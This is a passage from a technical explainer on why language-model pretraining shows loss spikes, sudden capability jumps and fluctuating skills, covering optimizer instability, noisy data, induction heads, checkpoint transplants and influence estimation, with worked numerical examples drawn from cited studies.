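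This also explains why inspecting only the batch that preceded a spike can mislead. If 5% of all batches contain such a sequence, but 50% of the batches that cause spikes do, the sequences are clearly involved. But the investigator has to check ordinary batches too to find the 5%. Something strange in the batch before a spike is weak evidence that it caused the spike if most batches contain something equally strange.

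Sometimes the data explains nearly everything. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated for a whole sequence. It also describes 16 small downward spikes in each training phase. Each phase's data came in 16 equal parts, and sorting had placed duplicate documents at about the same position in each part. Duplicates are easy to predict, so the loss dipped 16 times. The dips matched the parts in number and spacing, which makes coincidence very unlikely. They came from changes in the difficulty of the text, like Marin's level shift near step 190,000, and had no measurable effect on training.

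Some training software tests the bad-batch explanation automatically. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a program that cancels the update when it detects a spike and returns the same data to the run at a random later point. If the data were bad regardless of the model's state, it should often cause another spike. The report attributes spikes to interactions between data and optimizer state and says the method reduced their effects, but it does not state how often the returned data caused another spike, which would take almost no extra work to record.

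### How the optimizer can cause a spike

An optimizer can become unstable on perfectly ordinary text. Take the one-parameter loss ½hθ² again, where h is the curvature. Its gradient is hθ, so each step of plain gradient descent multiplies θ by

1 − ηh

If ηh is greater than 2, this factor is below −1. Each step then overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it started, so the loss grows. AdamW divides its updates by √v, so the condition becomes ηh/√v > 2 if we ignore the averaging of recent gradients. A run can cross this limit at a constant learning rate if the curvature rises or v shrinks.

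The running average v also lags behind changes in the gradients. If gradients suddenly triple and AdamW keeps 95% of the old v at each step, v rises only from 1 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4, and √v to 1.18. √v should have risen to 3, so the new gradient has about 2.5 times its proper influence. If AdamW keeps 99.9%, which is also common, the new gradient has almost 3 times its proper influence, and v takes on the order of 1,000 steps to adjust.

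*COPUS* uses this delay to explain spikes that follow an increase in batch size. Teams usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and the new rate applies immediately, while v still reflects the old gradients. For a few steps, the updates can therefore exceed the stability limit. The parameters overshoot, the gradients grow, and v grows with them until the updates are small enough again. After every spike reported in *COPUS*, the loss recovered within a few steps.

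The delay doesn't always make updates too large. Averaging over a larger batch removes noise, which usually makes gradients smaller, so the old v may be too big and make the updates too small. In that case, the higher learning rate is probably what crosses the limit. A branch run that raised only the batch size would test this. The same process could have caused the brief spike in Marin's 8-billion-parameter run after Marin changed several things at once, including increasing the batch size and learning rate.

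Gradients that become very small can also lead to a spike. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes while training a 10-million-parameter model on an artificial reasoning task. Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, kept 99.9% of its value at each step. Before each spike, v in several layers had been shrinking by about 0.1% per step, as happens when new gradients add almost nothing to it. After 1,000 such steps, √v is 39% smaller, so the same gradient produces a 65% larger update. Each spike followed a sustained period above the stability limit.

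In a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, spikes became less frequent when v kept less of its old value at each step. But the K2-Horizon models kept only 95% of the old value and still had hundreds of spikes.

Applying several fixes at once can hide which part of the system was unstable. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports loss spikes that could not be traced to any particular data and did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers. The spikes stopped after the developers moved the normalization layers and made v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, respond faster, so either change could have been responsible.

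In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the expert layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The routing seemed to make these values worse. After a spike, the software returned to a slightly earlier point in training and continued for a while with routing choices it had calculated in advance, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer changed together. This prevented further spikes with little overhead. The developers also limited the size of some values inside the experts throughout training, so the reported stability results from at least two measures.

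### Skipping batches at very high learning rates

Chen and colleagues tested the bad-batch explanation directly. They used high learning rates to cause loss spikes in small models, and studied fast spikes, which recover, separately from slow failures, which don't. One 162-million-parameter model had a peak learning rate of 0.15, compared with 0.0008 for the smallest K2-Horizon model.

Chen and colleagues' software skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. The loss soon spiked again on other data, as we would expect if the model's state were unstable. They conclude that filtering out individual batches does not fix the underlying cause.

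In another test, ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the most extreme losses removed the visible spikes but slowed the model's learning. This doesn't show that those tokens were bad, because they were selected for how badly the model was doing on them at the time. A different unstable model might have done badly on different tokens.

At the peak of a spike, the model's loss on predicting the ending of "Commandery" after "Command" was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The text came from the validation set, so it can't have caused the spike. The model's parameters had reached a point where a small change in context made an enormous difference to the loss.

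Chen and colleagues also prevented fast spikes without changing the data, by adding adjustable scaling factors to normalization layers that originally had none. They trained five pairs of models with matching seeds, adding the factors to one model in each pair. All five models without the factors spiked, and none of the five with them did.

These results are strong evidence about fast spikes at very high learning rates. They don't contradict the PaLM result, because they come from going back only one or two steps, which leaves the model almost unchanged. PaLM's restarts went back about 100 steps, and getting the K2-Horizon run past its worst stretch took a rewind of 3,500. At a normal learning rate, a model may also be far enough from instability that only a rare batch can trigger a spike, so skipping that batch would help for longer.

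The slow failures came instead from rounding errors in the model's output scores, called logits, as they drifted far from zero. A model turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding 500 to every score should not change the probabilities. AdamW tends to push all the scores in one direction because it divides the updates for common and rare tokens by different amounts. This drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic, but the 16-bit number format that most teams use can represent only every fourth whole number between 512 and 1,024. Scores of 600 and 601 both become 600, even though the second token should be 2.7 times as likely as the first.

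To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens with three levels of precision in the output layer. Models with the lowest precision failed first, those with the middle level failed later, and those with the highest remained stable with all five seeds. Z-loss, the penalty Marin used to stop the output layer of its 8-billion-parameter model from growing, also prevented the failure. The failing runs looked healthy for most of training, but an investigator who searched the batches just before the failure would not have found the cause there.

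### The same data with different initial parameters

Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, ran the test in the last row of the table of predictions. They trained two copies of a language model on the same data in the same order, but with different random initial parameters. The small fluctuations in training loss matched closely because both copies trained on the same easy and hard batches, but the spikes came at different steps. The validation loss also spiked, so the models themselves had temporarily become worse.

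This rules out the simplest bad-batch explanation for those spikes. Tian and Paquette argue that the data still matters, through its overall distribution rather than particular documents. They reproduced spikes in a much simpler model, a linear regression whose inputs have components of very unequal size. The typical size of component i is i^(−α), so a larger α concentrates more of the variation in the first few components.

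With α = 0.3 and 20,000 components, the first component accounts for less than 1% of the variance. No single component matters much, so their random effects largely average out. As Tian and Paquette raised the learning rate, this model went from stable to failing without spiking. With α = 0.9, the first component accounts for about 53% of the variance, so chance variation in a few components can disturb the whole model. This version spiked at learning rates just below the level at which training fails.

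Spikes in the simple model therefore needed both unequal inputs and a learning rate close to the limit. Removing unusual examples would not help much, because the unequal sizes are a property of all the data. This explanation is less certain for large language models. Tian and Paquette's language-model experiment used an optimizer setting known to cause spikes, in which v responds very slowly. A matching run with a different setting trained normally.

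### When noisy data makes the model unstable

Data can also damage a model gradually. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on the result. They studied divergence rather than brief spikes, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 steps.

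Each condition had 20 models trained with different seeds. With clean data, none diverged at any model size. At 540 million parameters, none diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and all 20 did when 70% were. Noise made from only five different tokens was much more harmful than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, but it hardly mattered which five. Deeper models were more sensitive to noise. With 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, 3 of 20 runs diverged with only 5% noise.

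The noise clearly caused these failures in the sense of making them much more likely, but it didn't determine the outcome of each run. Of four 1.3-billion-parameter runs with 15% noise that differed only in their seeds, two diverged and two didn't, so a single pair of runs could easily have made the noise look harmless.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to tell whether noisy data or a high learning rate had caused a run to diverge. An attention head gives each pair of words a score, and very large scores destabilise training by making the head put nearly all its weight on one word. At step 1,000, high learning rates led to divergence only in conditions where the largest score exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, divergence began at a largest score of about 1,800, and the largest score never reached 4,000. A diverging run whose largest score falls between these levels therefore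 probably has a data problem.

These thresholds held for several model sizes, but other teams can't simply copy them. An earlier study with a longer warm-up put the threshold for high learning rates at 10,000, measured at step 2,000. A team would need to find its own thresholds with small runs. The method also can't identify other causes, such as a software fault.

In these experiments, the data made the attention scores grow, and the large scores made training unstable. Skipping the last batch before the failure would have achieved little, because every batch contained the noise. Replaying that batch from a healthy checkpoint would have wrongly suggested that the data was not the cause. Similarly, PaLM's replays are good evidence that a few bad batches near each spike did not cause it, but they can't rule out that earlier data had made the model fragile.

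### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin first tried to stop the loss spikes in its 32-billion-parameter run by tightening the limit on gradient size, because large gradients usually came just before a spike. The team lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.2, which was about the normal gradient size, but the spikes continued.

Unusually large updates came even earlier, before the large gradients. The team next added a filter that shrank any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and later skipped such updates altogether. This may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The large updates could have been an early symptom of the instability rather than its cause. Limiting an update also changes only its size, so many smaller updates in a harmful direction can still do damage. The accidental lapse in the filter makes this test less clear.

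By step 80,000, the loss was no longer recovering fully after spikes. Marin skipped the step where the bad spike occurred, but this did not help. It then rebuilt the optimizer state using records from the last good checkpoint. The spikes returned after a few thousand stable steps, so a corrupted optimizer state is unlikely to explain them by itself.

Next the team kept the parameters and replaced AdamW with another optimizer, Muon. That run spiked slightly later and eventually began to get steadily worse. This is weaker evidence, because the team had not tuned Muon for the model and used a higher learning rate with it, so poor tuning could have caused the failure.

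Finally, Marin added QK-Norm. It kept the parameters and optimizer state but dropped the learning rate and raised it again over 1,000 steps. The loss was worse at first but recovered within 6.5 to 10 billion tokens, or about 200 to 300 steps. The spikes disappeared for the next 80,000 steps. Marin concluded that the problem was in the attention layers.

That is probably right. QK-Norm limits attention scores directly, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it prevented every divergence, even with 70% noise. But those experiments also show that its success is weak evidence of where the instability began. If noisy or badly shuffled data had made Marin's attention scores grow, QK-Norm would have stopped that too. Training continued with the poor shuffle until step 160,000, well after the spikes had stopped, so the shuffle can't have caused them without some weakness in the model.

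The learning-rate change is a smaller source of doubt. A low rate for 1,000 steps can't directly prevent spikes in the following 79,000, but it might have let the parameters reach a more stable position. Between the two phases of training the largest K2-Horizon model, the team discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate from near zero over 1,000 steps. The second phase still had 109 spikes, including those in discarded branches, so this treatment doesn't reliably stop them. The comparison is rough because that model had a different architecture and its data mixture changed at the same time.

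Marin could have settled the question by running one more branch from step 80,000 with the same learning-rate warm-up but without QK-Norm. It would have had to run longer than the few thousand steps for which the rebuilt optimizer state had seemed to work. At Marin's batch size, 5,000 steps would have used about 170 billion tokens, or 6% of what the model had already trained on. Measuring the largest attention scores in the checkpoints saved before step 80,000 would take less compute. If those scores had not been growing, Marin's explanation would be much less convincing.

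## Sudden changes when nothing in the run was altered

When the loss spikes, an investigator can at least suspect a particular batch. But a score can also jump during a long stretch in which the team kept the data mixture and learning rate the same. The cause may then be a change that nobody recorded, or the network's own development, which does not appear in the log.

### The jump in Bilibili's exam scores

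Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model scored around 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval for its first trillion tokens, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores climbed to about 33 and 36. Li and colleagues had not changed the data mixture or the learning rate, and the decay phase was still 1.2 trillion tokens away.

At 4 million tokens per step, the climb took about 50,000 steps, so it was sudden only relative to the whole run. Even so, about three quarters of the MMLU gain in the constant phase came in a twelfth of that phase, based on the score of 35.3 for the checkpoint that Bilibili released from just before the decay phase.

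Chance is a poor explanation for the rise in scores, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a guessing model's score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. Scores on two exams in different languages also rose together, which makes a narrow cause, such as a leaked copy of one exam, less likely.

Li and colleagues don't explain the jump, but they suggest that good data and a high, constant learning rate let the model do well before the decay phase. Both conditions had been in place almost from the start, so although they may have made the improvement possible, they don't explain why it came after a trillion tokens.

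The scores had by then passed those of several models with 7 billion parameters, which is less impressive than it sounds. In Bilibili's tests, one of these models, OLMo-7B, scored 72 on HellaSwag but only 28 on MMLU. A model can evidently predict ordinary text well and still do little better than guess on the exam. Bilibili's model may therefore have lacked something specific to multiple-choice exams, and several explanations remain open:

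| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the evaluation code | Rescore all saved checkpoints with one version | The jump disappears |
| An unrecorded change in the training software | Replay the same text with the earlier software | The scores stay low |
| An unusual stretch of text | Continue from 1.0 trillion tokens on other text from the same mixture | The scores stay low or rise at another time |
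| Learning to answer by letter | Also score the full wording of each answer | The wording scores rise earlier or more smoothly |
| Steady improvement passing a threshold | Compare several runs at equal loss | The exam scores rise at the same loss in each |
| A new mechanism in the network | Copy parts of a later checkpoint into an earlier one | The earlier checkpoint's scores rise |

Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, an unusual stretch of text might have helped the model form a mechanism for choosing letters. Du and colleagues' results give some support to the threshold explanation, because their models also did no better than guessing on both exams until their loss had fallen far enough.

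A hidden change in the effective learning rate seems unlikely. With Bilibili's settings, the parameters average their updates over about 80 billion tokens, so the parameters' magnitude had probably settled long before the trillionth token.

The test with other text would have taken Bilibili about two days on the same hardware, since the branch is 200 billion tokens long and the whole model took about 28 days to train. Outsiders can't run the test because it needs a checkpoint from 1.0 trillion tokens, and the intermediate checkpoint that Bilibili released is from more than a trillion tokens later.

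### How gradual learning can produce a jump

A network can improve suddenly without any sudden cause if a skill needs several parts and no part is much use alone. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, are the best-studied example.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained small networks with two layers of attention on a matching task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them was useless. The network soon learned to pick one of the two labels it had just seen, which made it right half the time. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a long time and then jumped to 99.99%.

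An induction head needs three steps to do this task. Heads in the first layer link each label to the character before it, a head in the second layer matches the final character with the linked characters, and the network then copies the matching label to its output.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect with three vectors that the network learns as a product, and three single numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose a, b and c should multiply to 1, and the loss is

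½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is only about 0.01, because b and c are still small. With very small training steps, the product takes 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. If b and c are already 1, a reaches 0.73 in 1.2 units with no plateau. All three numbers grow continuously, and no separate event occurs when the product starts to rise quickly.

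Singh and colleagues tested whether induction heads form like this by fixing chosen computations in their finished form from the first training step, a method they call clamping. The rest of the network learned as usual. They used a version of the network with one active head in the second layer.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
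| Linking | Matching and copying | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | Linking and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| Linking and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| Linking and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

The plateau nearly or completely disappeared when the network had only one part left to learn. This is good evidence that the jump happened because the parts depended on one another. Earlier work had focused on linking and matching, but clamping showed that copying mattered too.

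Clamping also showed which part determined when the jump occurred. When Singh and colleagues used more characters, the jump came later because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. More labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. A change in the data could therefore delay a jump by slowing one part long before the jump occurs, so an investigator may have to search the log much further back than the time of the jump.

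The second-layer heads in the finished network duplicated one another's work, so switching off any one of them reduced accuracy by at most about 1%. That result alone might wrongly suggest that no head mattered. The strongest head was right 98% of the time with the others switched off, and the others together did as well without it. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of these heads at a time, each head eventually learned the task, but at different points in training and more slowly than the full network.

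Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured the hidden progress directly in a one-layer network trained to add neighbouring numbers, by tracking how much of its attention went to the numbers it needed. That share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly fell. The network learned the task sooner when they multiplied the attention to those numbers by 10, and the plateau lasted much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

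Supplying fully trained attention weights and input embeddings from the start removed the plateau, but supplying the fully trained layers that follow attention did not. Slow learning of attention was therefore the main obstacle in this task. The measurement required knowing in advance where the network should attend, which nobody knows for a benchmark like MMLU.

### Suppressing an attention pattern in BERT

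Chen and colleagues tested whether one development depended on another in a model trained on real text. In BERT, attention heads began linking grammatically related words shortly before the scores on the grammar test BLiMP rose. If the skill depended on the attention pattern, preventing the pattern should prevent the rise. They therefore added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between related words

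A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Attention between related words | Ordinary loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When Chen and colleagues discouraged the pattern throughout training, neither sudden rise appeared. This is much stronger evidence than the order of the two rises, because they changed the suspected cause and the later breakthrough disappeared. But the final scores don't show that all grammatical ability depended on the pattern. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, and the suppressed models still gained 17 points above that, compared with 24 for ordinary models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways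 to represent some of what it had missed.

The penalty could also have done harm by discouraging heads from attending to related words for any purpose. This is less of a worry because when Chen and colleagues changed the timing of the attention pattern, the rise in grammar scores still came after it.

Across seeds, finished models with more of the attention pattern were no better at grammar, so an investigator comparing them could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the pattern didn't matter. A threshold would explain this result, because if every ordinary model has enough of the pattern, having more makes no difference. When Chen and colleagues encouraged the pattern, grammar scores began to rise sharply before the pattern had finished growing, which fits that explanation.

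Disabling the heads in a finished model can lead to the opposite mistake. The rest of the network may have adapted to their output, so disabling them hurts performance even if the model could have learned the skill without them.

The effect of the penalty also depended on when it stopped. A brief penalty on the pattern made it appear earlier and more strongly afterwards, although the benefit to the model faded with longer training. A penalty that lasted too long prevented the sudden rise. Removing the penalty at around step 6,000, when the suppressed models were partway through learning a different strategy, produced the worst models. The same change can therefore be harmless at one point in a run and damaging a few thousand steps later, even though the settings are the same at both points.

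### The same set-up, different dates

If a jump comes from the network's development, its timing may depend on the random initial parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared ten versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model saw a string of numbers followed by most of the same string, and had to supply the last number. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten versions learned to do this, but at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some versions never learned to do it.

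*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that in one of the largest versions, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6. Pass/fail scoring can't have produced the jump, because the measure is a probability. Someone who had watched only that run would have had a precise date to investigate, and might well have found an unrelated log entry close to it. The other versions show that the date depended partly on the random seed.

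The researchers took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing skill. This makes attention a very plausible bottleneck, but the size of the recovery is probably inflated because the researchers chose those heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer on the same prompt.

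The dates also varied between prompts for the same task, even within one model. The researchers suspect that a model can learn how to copy before it learns to recognise every situation that calls for copying. A team that tests a single prompt may therefore be dating when the model learned to recognise that the prompt calls for copying, not when it learned to copy. The experiments covered simple tasks and models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so it is unknown how much the dates vary in large models.

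Larger versions tended to learn the tasks earlier. The shorter account compares each attention head to a lottery ticket, because more heads give the network more chances to find a useful pattern. Dividing a network of the same width into more heads sped up learning in an artificial task, which supports the comparison.

Seeds can also change how abrupt an improvement looks across model sizes. Zhao and colleagues found that the same addition skill could appear to improve smoothly or jump suddenly as models grew, depending on which seed they kept fixed.

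For Bilibili's jump, the most direct test would be to retrain the model with a different seed and the same data order. If the scores rose at 700 billion tokens in one run and 1.6 trillion in another, the jump could be explained without an event at 1.0 trillion. If they rose at the same point again, the team could change the data order to find out whether the text mattered. Each run would take about four weeks on the original hardware, so the team would probably have to try this on a smaller model first, though a smaller model might never show the jump.

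### A transplant from a later checkpoint

Some unexplained changes recur in every run. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In "Mary and John went to a shop, and John handed a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period.

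Dahiya and Blondin checked for this dip in nine more runs of the same size, in which the seed, data order or initial parameters differed. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, to an average low of 28%, so an unlucky batch or set of initial parameters can't be the main explanation. With only one run, the dip would look like damage, and an investigator might search the preceding batches for the cause.

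They traced the dip to two computations that developed at different times. A group of attention heads was already copying the repeated name into the model's prediction. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name shifted the model's preference towards the right answer. In the finished model, another head lowers the probability of the repeated name. That head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second appearance at step 2,000, and 85% at step 3,000, as the model began to recover.

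In the most informative test, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the suppressing head's final parameters into the same position in the checkpoint at the bottom of the dip and left everything else unchanged. They measured the preference as the logit (output score) of the correct name minus that of the repeated name.

| Model | Before transplant | After transplant | Share of the final improvement recovered | Accuracy after transplant |
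|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% | 89% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% | 81% |

The finished 160-million-parameter model scores +3.79 on this measure, so the full improvement is 4.54 points, of which the transplant supplied 1.60.

Imposing attention patterns, as in the Pythia copying experiment, gives the earlier model a result the later model has already computed for that prompt. A transplanted head has to work with the signals the earlier model supplies, so the recovery is stronger evidence that this head learned an important part of what the earlier model lacked.

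The head wasn't the only part that helped the models choose the right name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output in the finished models with an average, the models still chose correctly 78%, 90% and 99% of the time, in order of size. A transplant also shows only that a part can improve the earlier model, not that the recovery in the ordinary run would have failed without it. Testing this would require blocking the head's development during training, much as Chen and colleagues blocked the attention pattern in BERT.

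The experiment also does not explain why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order. They say that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

A transplant test of Bilibili's jump would need checkpoints from before and after the jump, but very little computing power. If copying a few attention heads from the checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens into the checkpoint at 1.0 trillion raised the earlier checkpoint's scores, the team would know which mechanism to track through the checkpoints in between. It would still have to find out why that mechanism developed when it did.

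### What stays the same across runs

Variation between seeds can make training look more chaotic than it is. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences.

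All the models went through similar phases. Early on, their predictions were closest to those based on how common each word is. They then moved closer to predictions based on the previous word, and later to those based on longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models of their own, with six seeds for each of three architectures, only one of which was a transformer. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

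This is consistent with the findings about random dates, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A skill that affects one word in a thousand could appear at very different times in two models and hardly change the correlation over all words. The 18 models also trained for only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, so we can't infer from their similarity how regular a change after a trillion tokens would be.

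Broad early changes therefore seem to follow a fairly regular path, while individual skills can appear at different times. The dip with repeated names is one of the regular changes. An investigator who has other runs of a similar model should look for the same change in them before searching the log. If it appears at about the same step each time, even with different data orders, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the architecture or the overall data mixture.

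### Repeated reversals in OLMo 3

The binary search used to date Pythia's jumps works only if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it. The researchers checked that this held for their tasks. However, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found skills that repeatedly vanished and came back, a pattern they call mode-hopping.

In the most striking example, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum breaks the sequence. If it is 68 − 62, a model that calculates should answer 6, while one that continues the sequence should answer 33. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the sequence answer. The open model OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

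Similar swings occurred in other tests. When the prompt contained facts about a historical figure but not the name, OLMo 3 32B identified the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. But its accuracy on follow-up questions about that person ranged from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy evaluation.** Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period. The sum test has 494 questions, so sampling error is only about 2 points.
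- **Pass/fail scoring.** The swings remained when they plotted the difference between the probabilities of the two answers.
- **Trouble following instructions.** In most tests they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model did not have to write its answer in a particular form.
- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for their size.
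- **Instability from step to step.** One further training step hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate.
- **Fluctuation around a stable average.** Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

These checks make a simple measurement fault very unlikely. The last two are less conclusive about training itself, because the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart and many small steps could add up to a large drift between them.

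The swings may also look larger than the changes inside the model. Every question follows the same kind of sequence, so a change in how strongly the model favours continuing the sequence can affect all the answers together. Suppose the odds on every question shift from 4 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 4 to 1 against it. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 0%, and the difference in probability goes from +0.6 to −0.6. The mechanisms for doing the sum and continuing the sequence could still be intact, with only the balance between them changed. Plotting the logarithm of the odds would show more clearly how far the balance had moved.

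Wen and colleagues explain the swings as a competition for limited capacity between mechanisms that solve the task and simpler ones that the model learned early in training. In their account, recent data affects which of them win. In the original post of May 2026, they wrote that the data in each window of training "decides which circuits win". The abstract of the September version weakens this to "may decide", although its introduction still uses "determines".

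The more cautious wording is better supported. Wen and colleagues did not identify the competing mechanisms inside the model, and the idea that recent data steers them does not fit well with the fact that OLMo 3's developers shuffled the training data at random. Wen and colleagues themselves cite this shuffling as a reason to rule out data sampling as a confounding factor.

Two windows of 20 billion shuffled tokens should be almost identical in overall content. If documents average 1,000 tokens, each window has about 20 million of them. If 1% of those encourage the model to continue sequences, each window has about 200,000 such documents, and that number would typically vary by only about 450, or 0.2%. For the data to cause such large swings, the model would have to be extremely sensitive to small differences, or the influence would have to come from rare documents or the last few batches.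 The count of a document type that appears once in a million documents would typically vary by more than 20% between windows.

The swings also don't seem to reflect a single change across the whole model, because a checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another. Even between two collections of film reviews with the same task, labelling positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, the correlation in performance across checkpoints was only 0.43. It was much stronger between paraphrased versions of the same collection. The balance therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the text in the prompt.

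The most direct evidence about the role of data comes from further training. Wen and colleagues took an intermediate OLMo 3 32B checkpoint and trained it separately on three selections of its original data: a random one, one of text associated with better results on the sum test during the original run, and one of text associated with worse results. The score kept swinging with the random selection, but stayed high with the second and low with the third, as they had intended.

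This is evidence that data can influence which behaviour a model ends up with. If the data in those parts of the run had played no role in the original swings, the selected text should have had the same effect as random text. However, Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and it used one test and one starting checkpoint. If each of the two selected branches had an even chance of ending on either side, both would end on the intended side one time in four, though they would be less likely to stay there. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary differences between shuffled windows were large enough to cause the original swings.

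A replay could test that more directly. An investigator could train several other high-scoring checkpoints on the text that OLMo 3 processed between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens. If their scores also collapsed, the text would be a likely cause. The investigator could also train the 2.17-trillion-token checkpoint further on several other samples from the same mixture. If its score usually collapsed anyway, the state of the model would matter more than that particular text. OLMo 3's developers released the data and hundreds of checkpoints, so other researchers with enough computing power could run both tests.

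The swings can affect the results of further training as well as scores on these small tests. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. After identical further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on the science test GPQA and the later one 29.8%. They also trained a series of checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, while others became slightly safer. The starting checkpoint alone can change the result, so a team that attributes a change in behaviour to its post-training data should repeat that training from neighbouring checkpoints.

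## Tracing a change to particular training data or rewards

An investigator who suspects the training text has to find out which documents mattered, and a large run may use billions of them. Measuring each document's effect by leaving it out would take a full training run per document. Most researchers therefore estimate these effects from a trained model, though a few have retrained models to measure them directly.

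### Giving one example slightly more weight

Influence estimation asks how much a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more towards the loss. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, give the classical formula, which dates from the 1970s:

influence of example i on φ = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the loss on a test question, ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, ∇ is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. All are evaluated at the parameters that minimise that total loss.

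Suppose a model has a single parameter, the example's loss has a slope of 2, the total loss has a curvature of 50 and the test loss has a slope of 0.5. Giving the example extra weight ε moves the minimum by −2ε/50, or −0.04ε, which changes the test loss by −0.02ε. Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the formula predicts that the test loss would rise by 0.02.

The formula assumes that training has settled at a single minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is true of a large neural network. If the curvature in the example were 0.01 instead of 50, the predicted change would be 5,000 times as large. Researchers usually add a constant to the curvature to prevent this, but then the answer depends partly on the constant. The formula also ignores the order of the data, and it is least reliable in the middle of a run, when the model is far from any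 minimum.

### Why an example's influence changes during training

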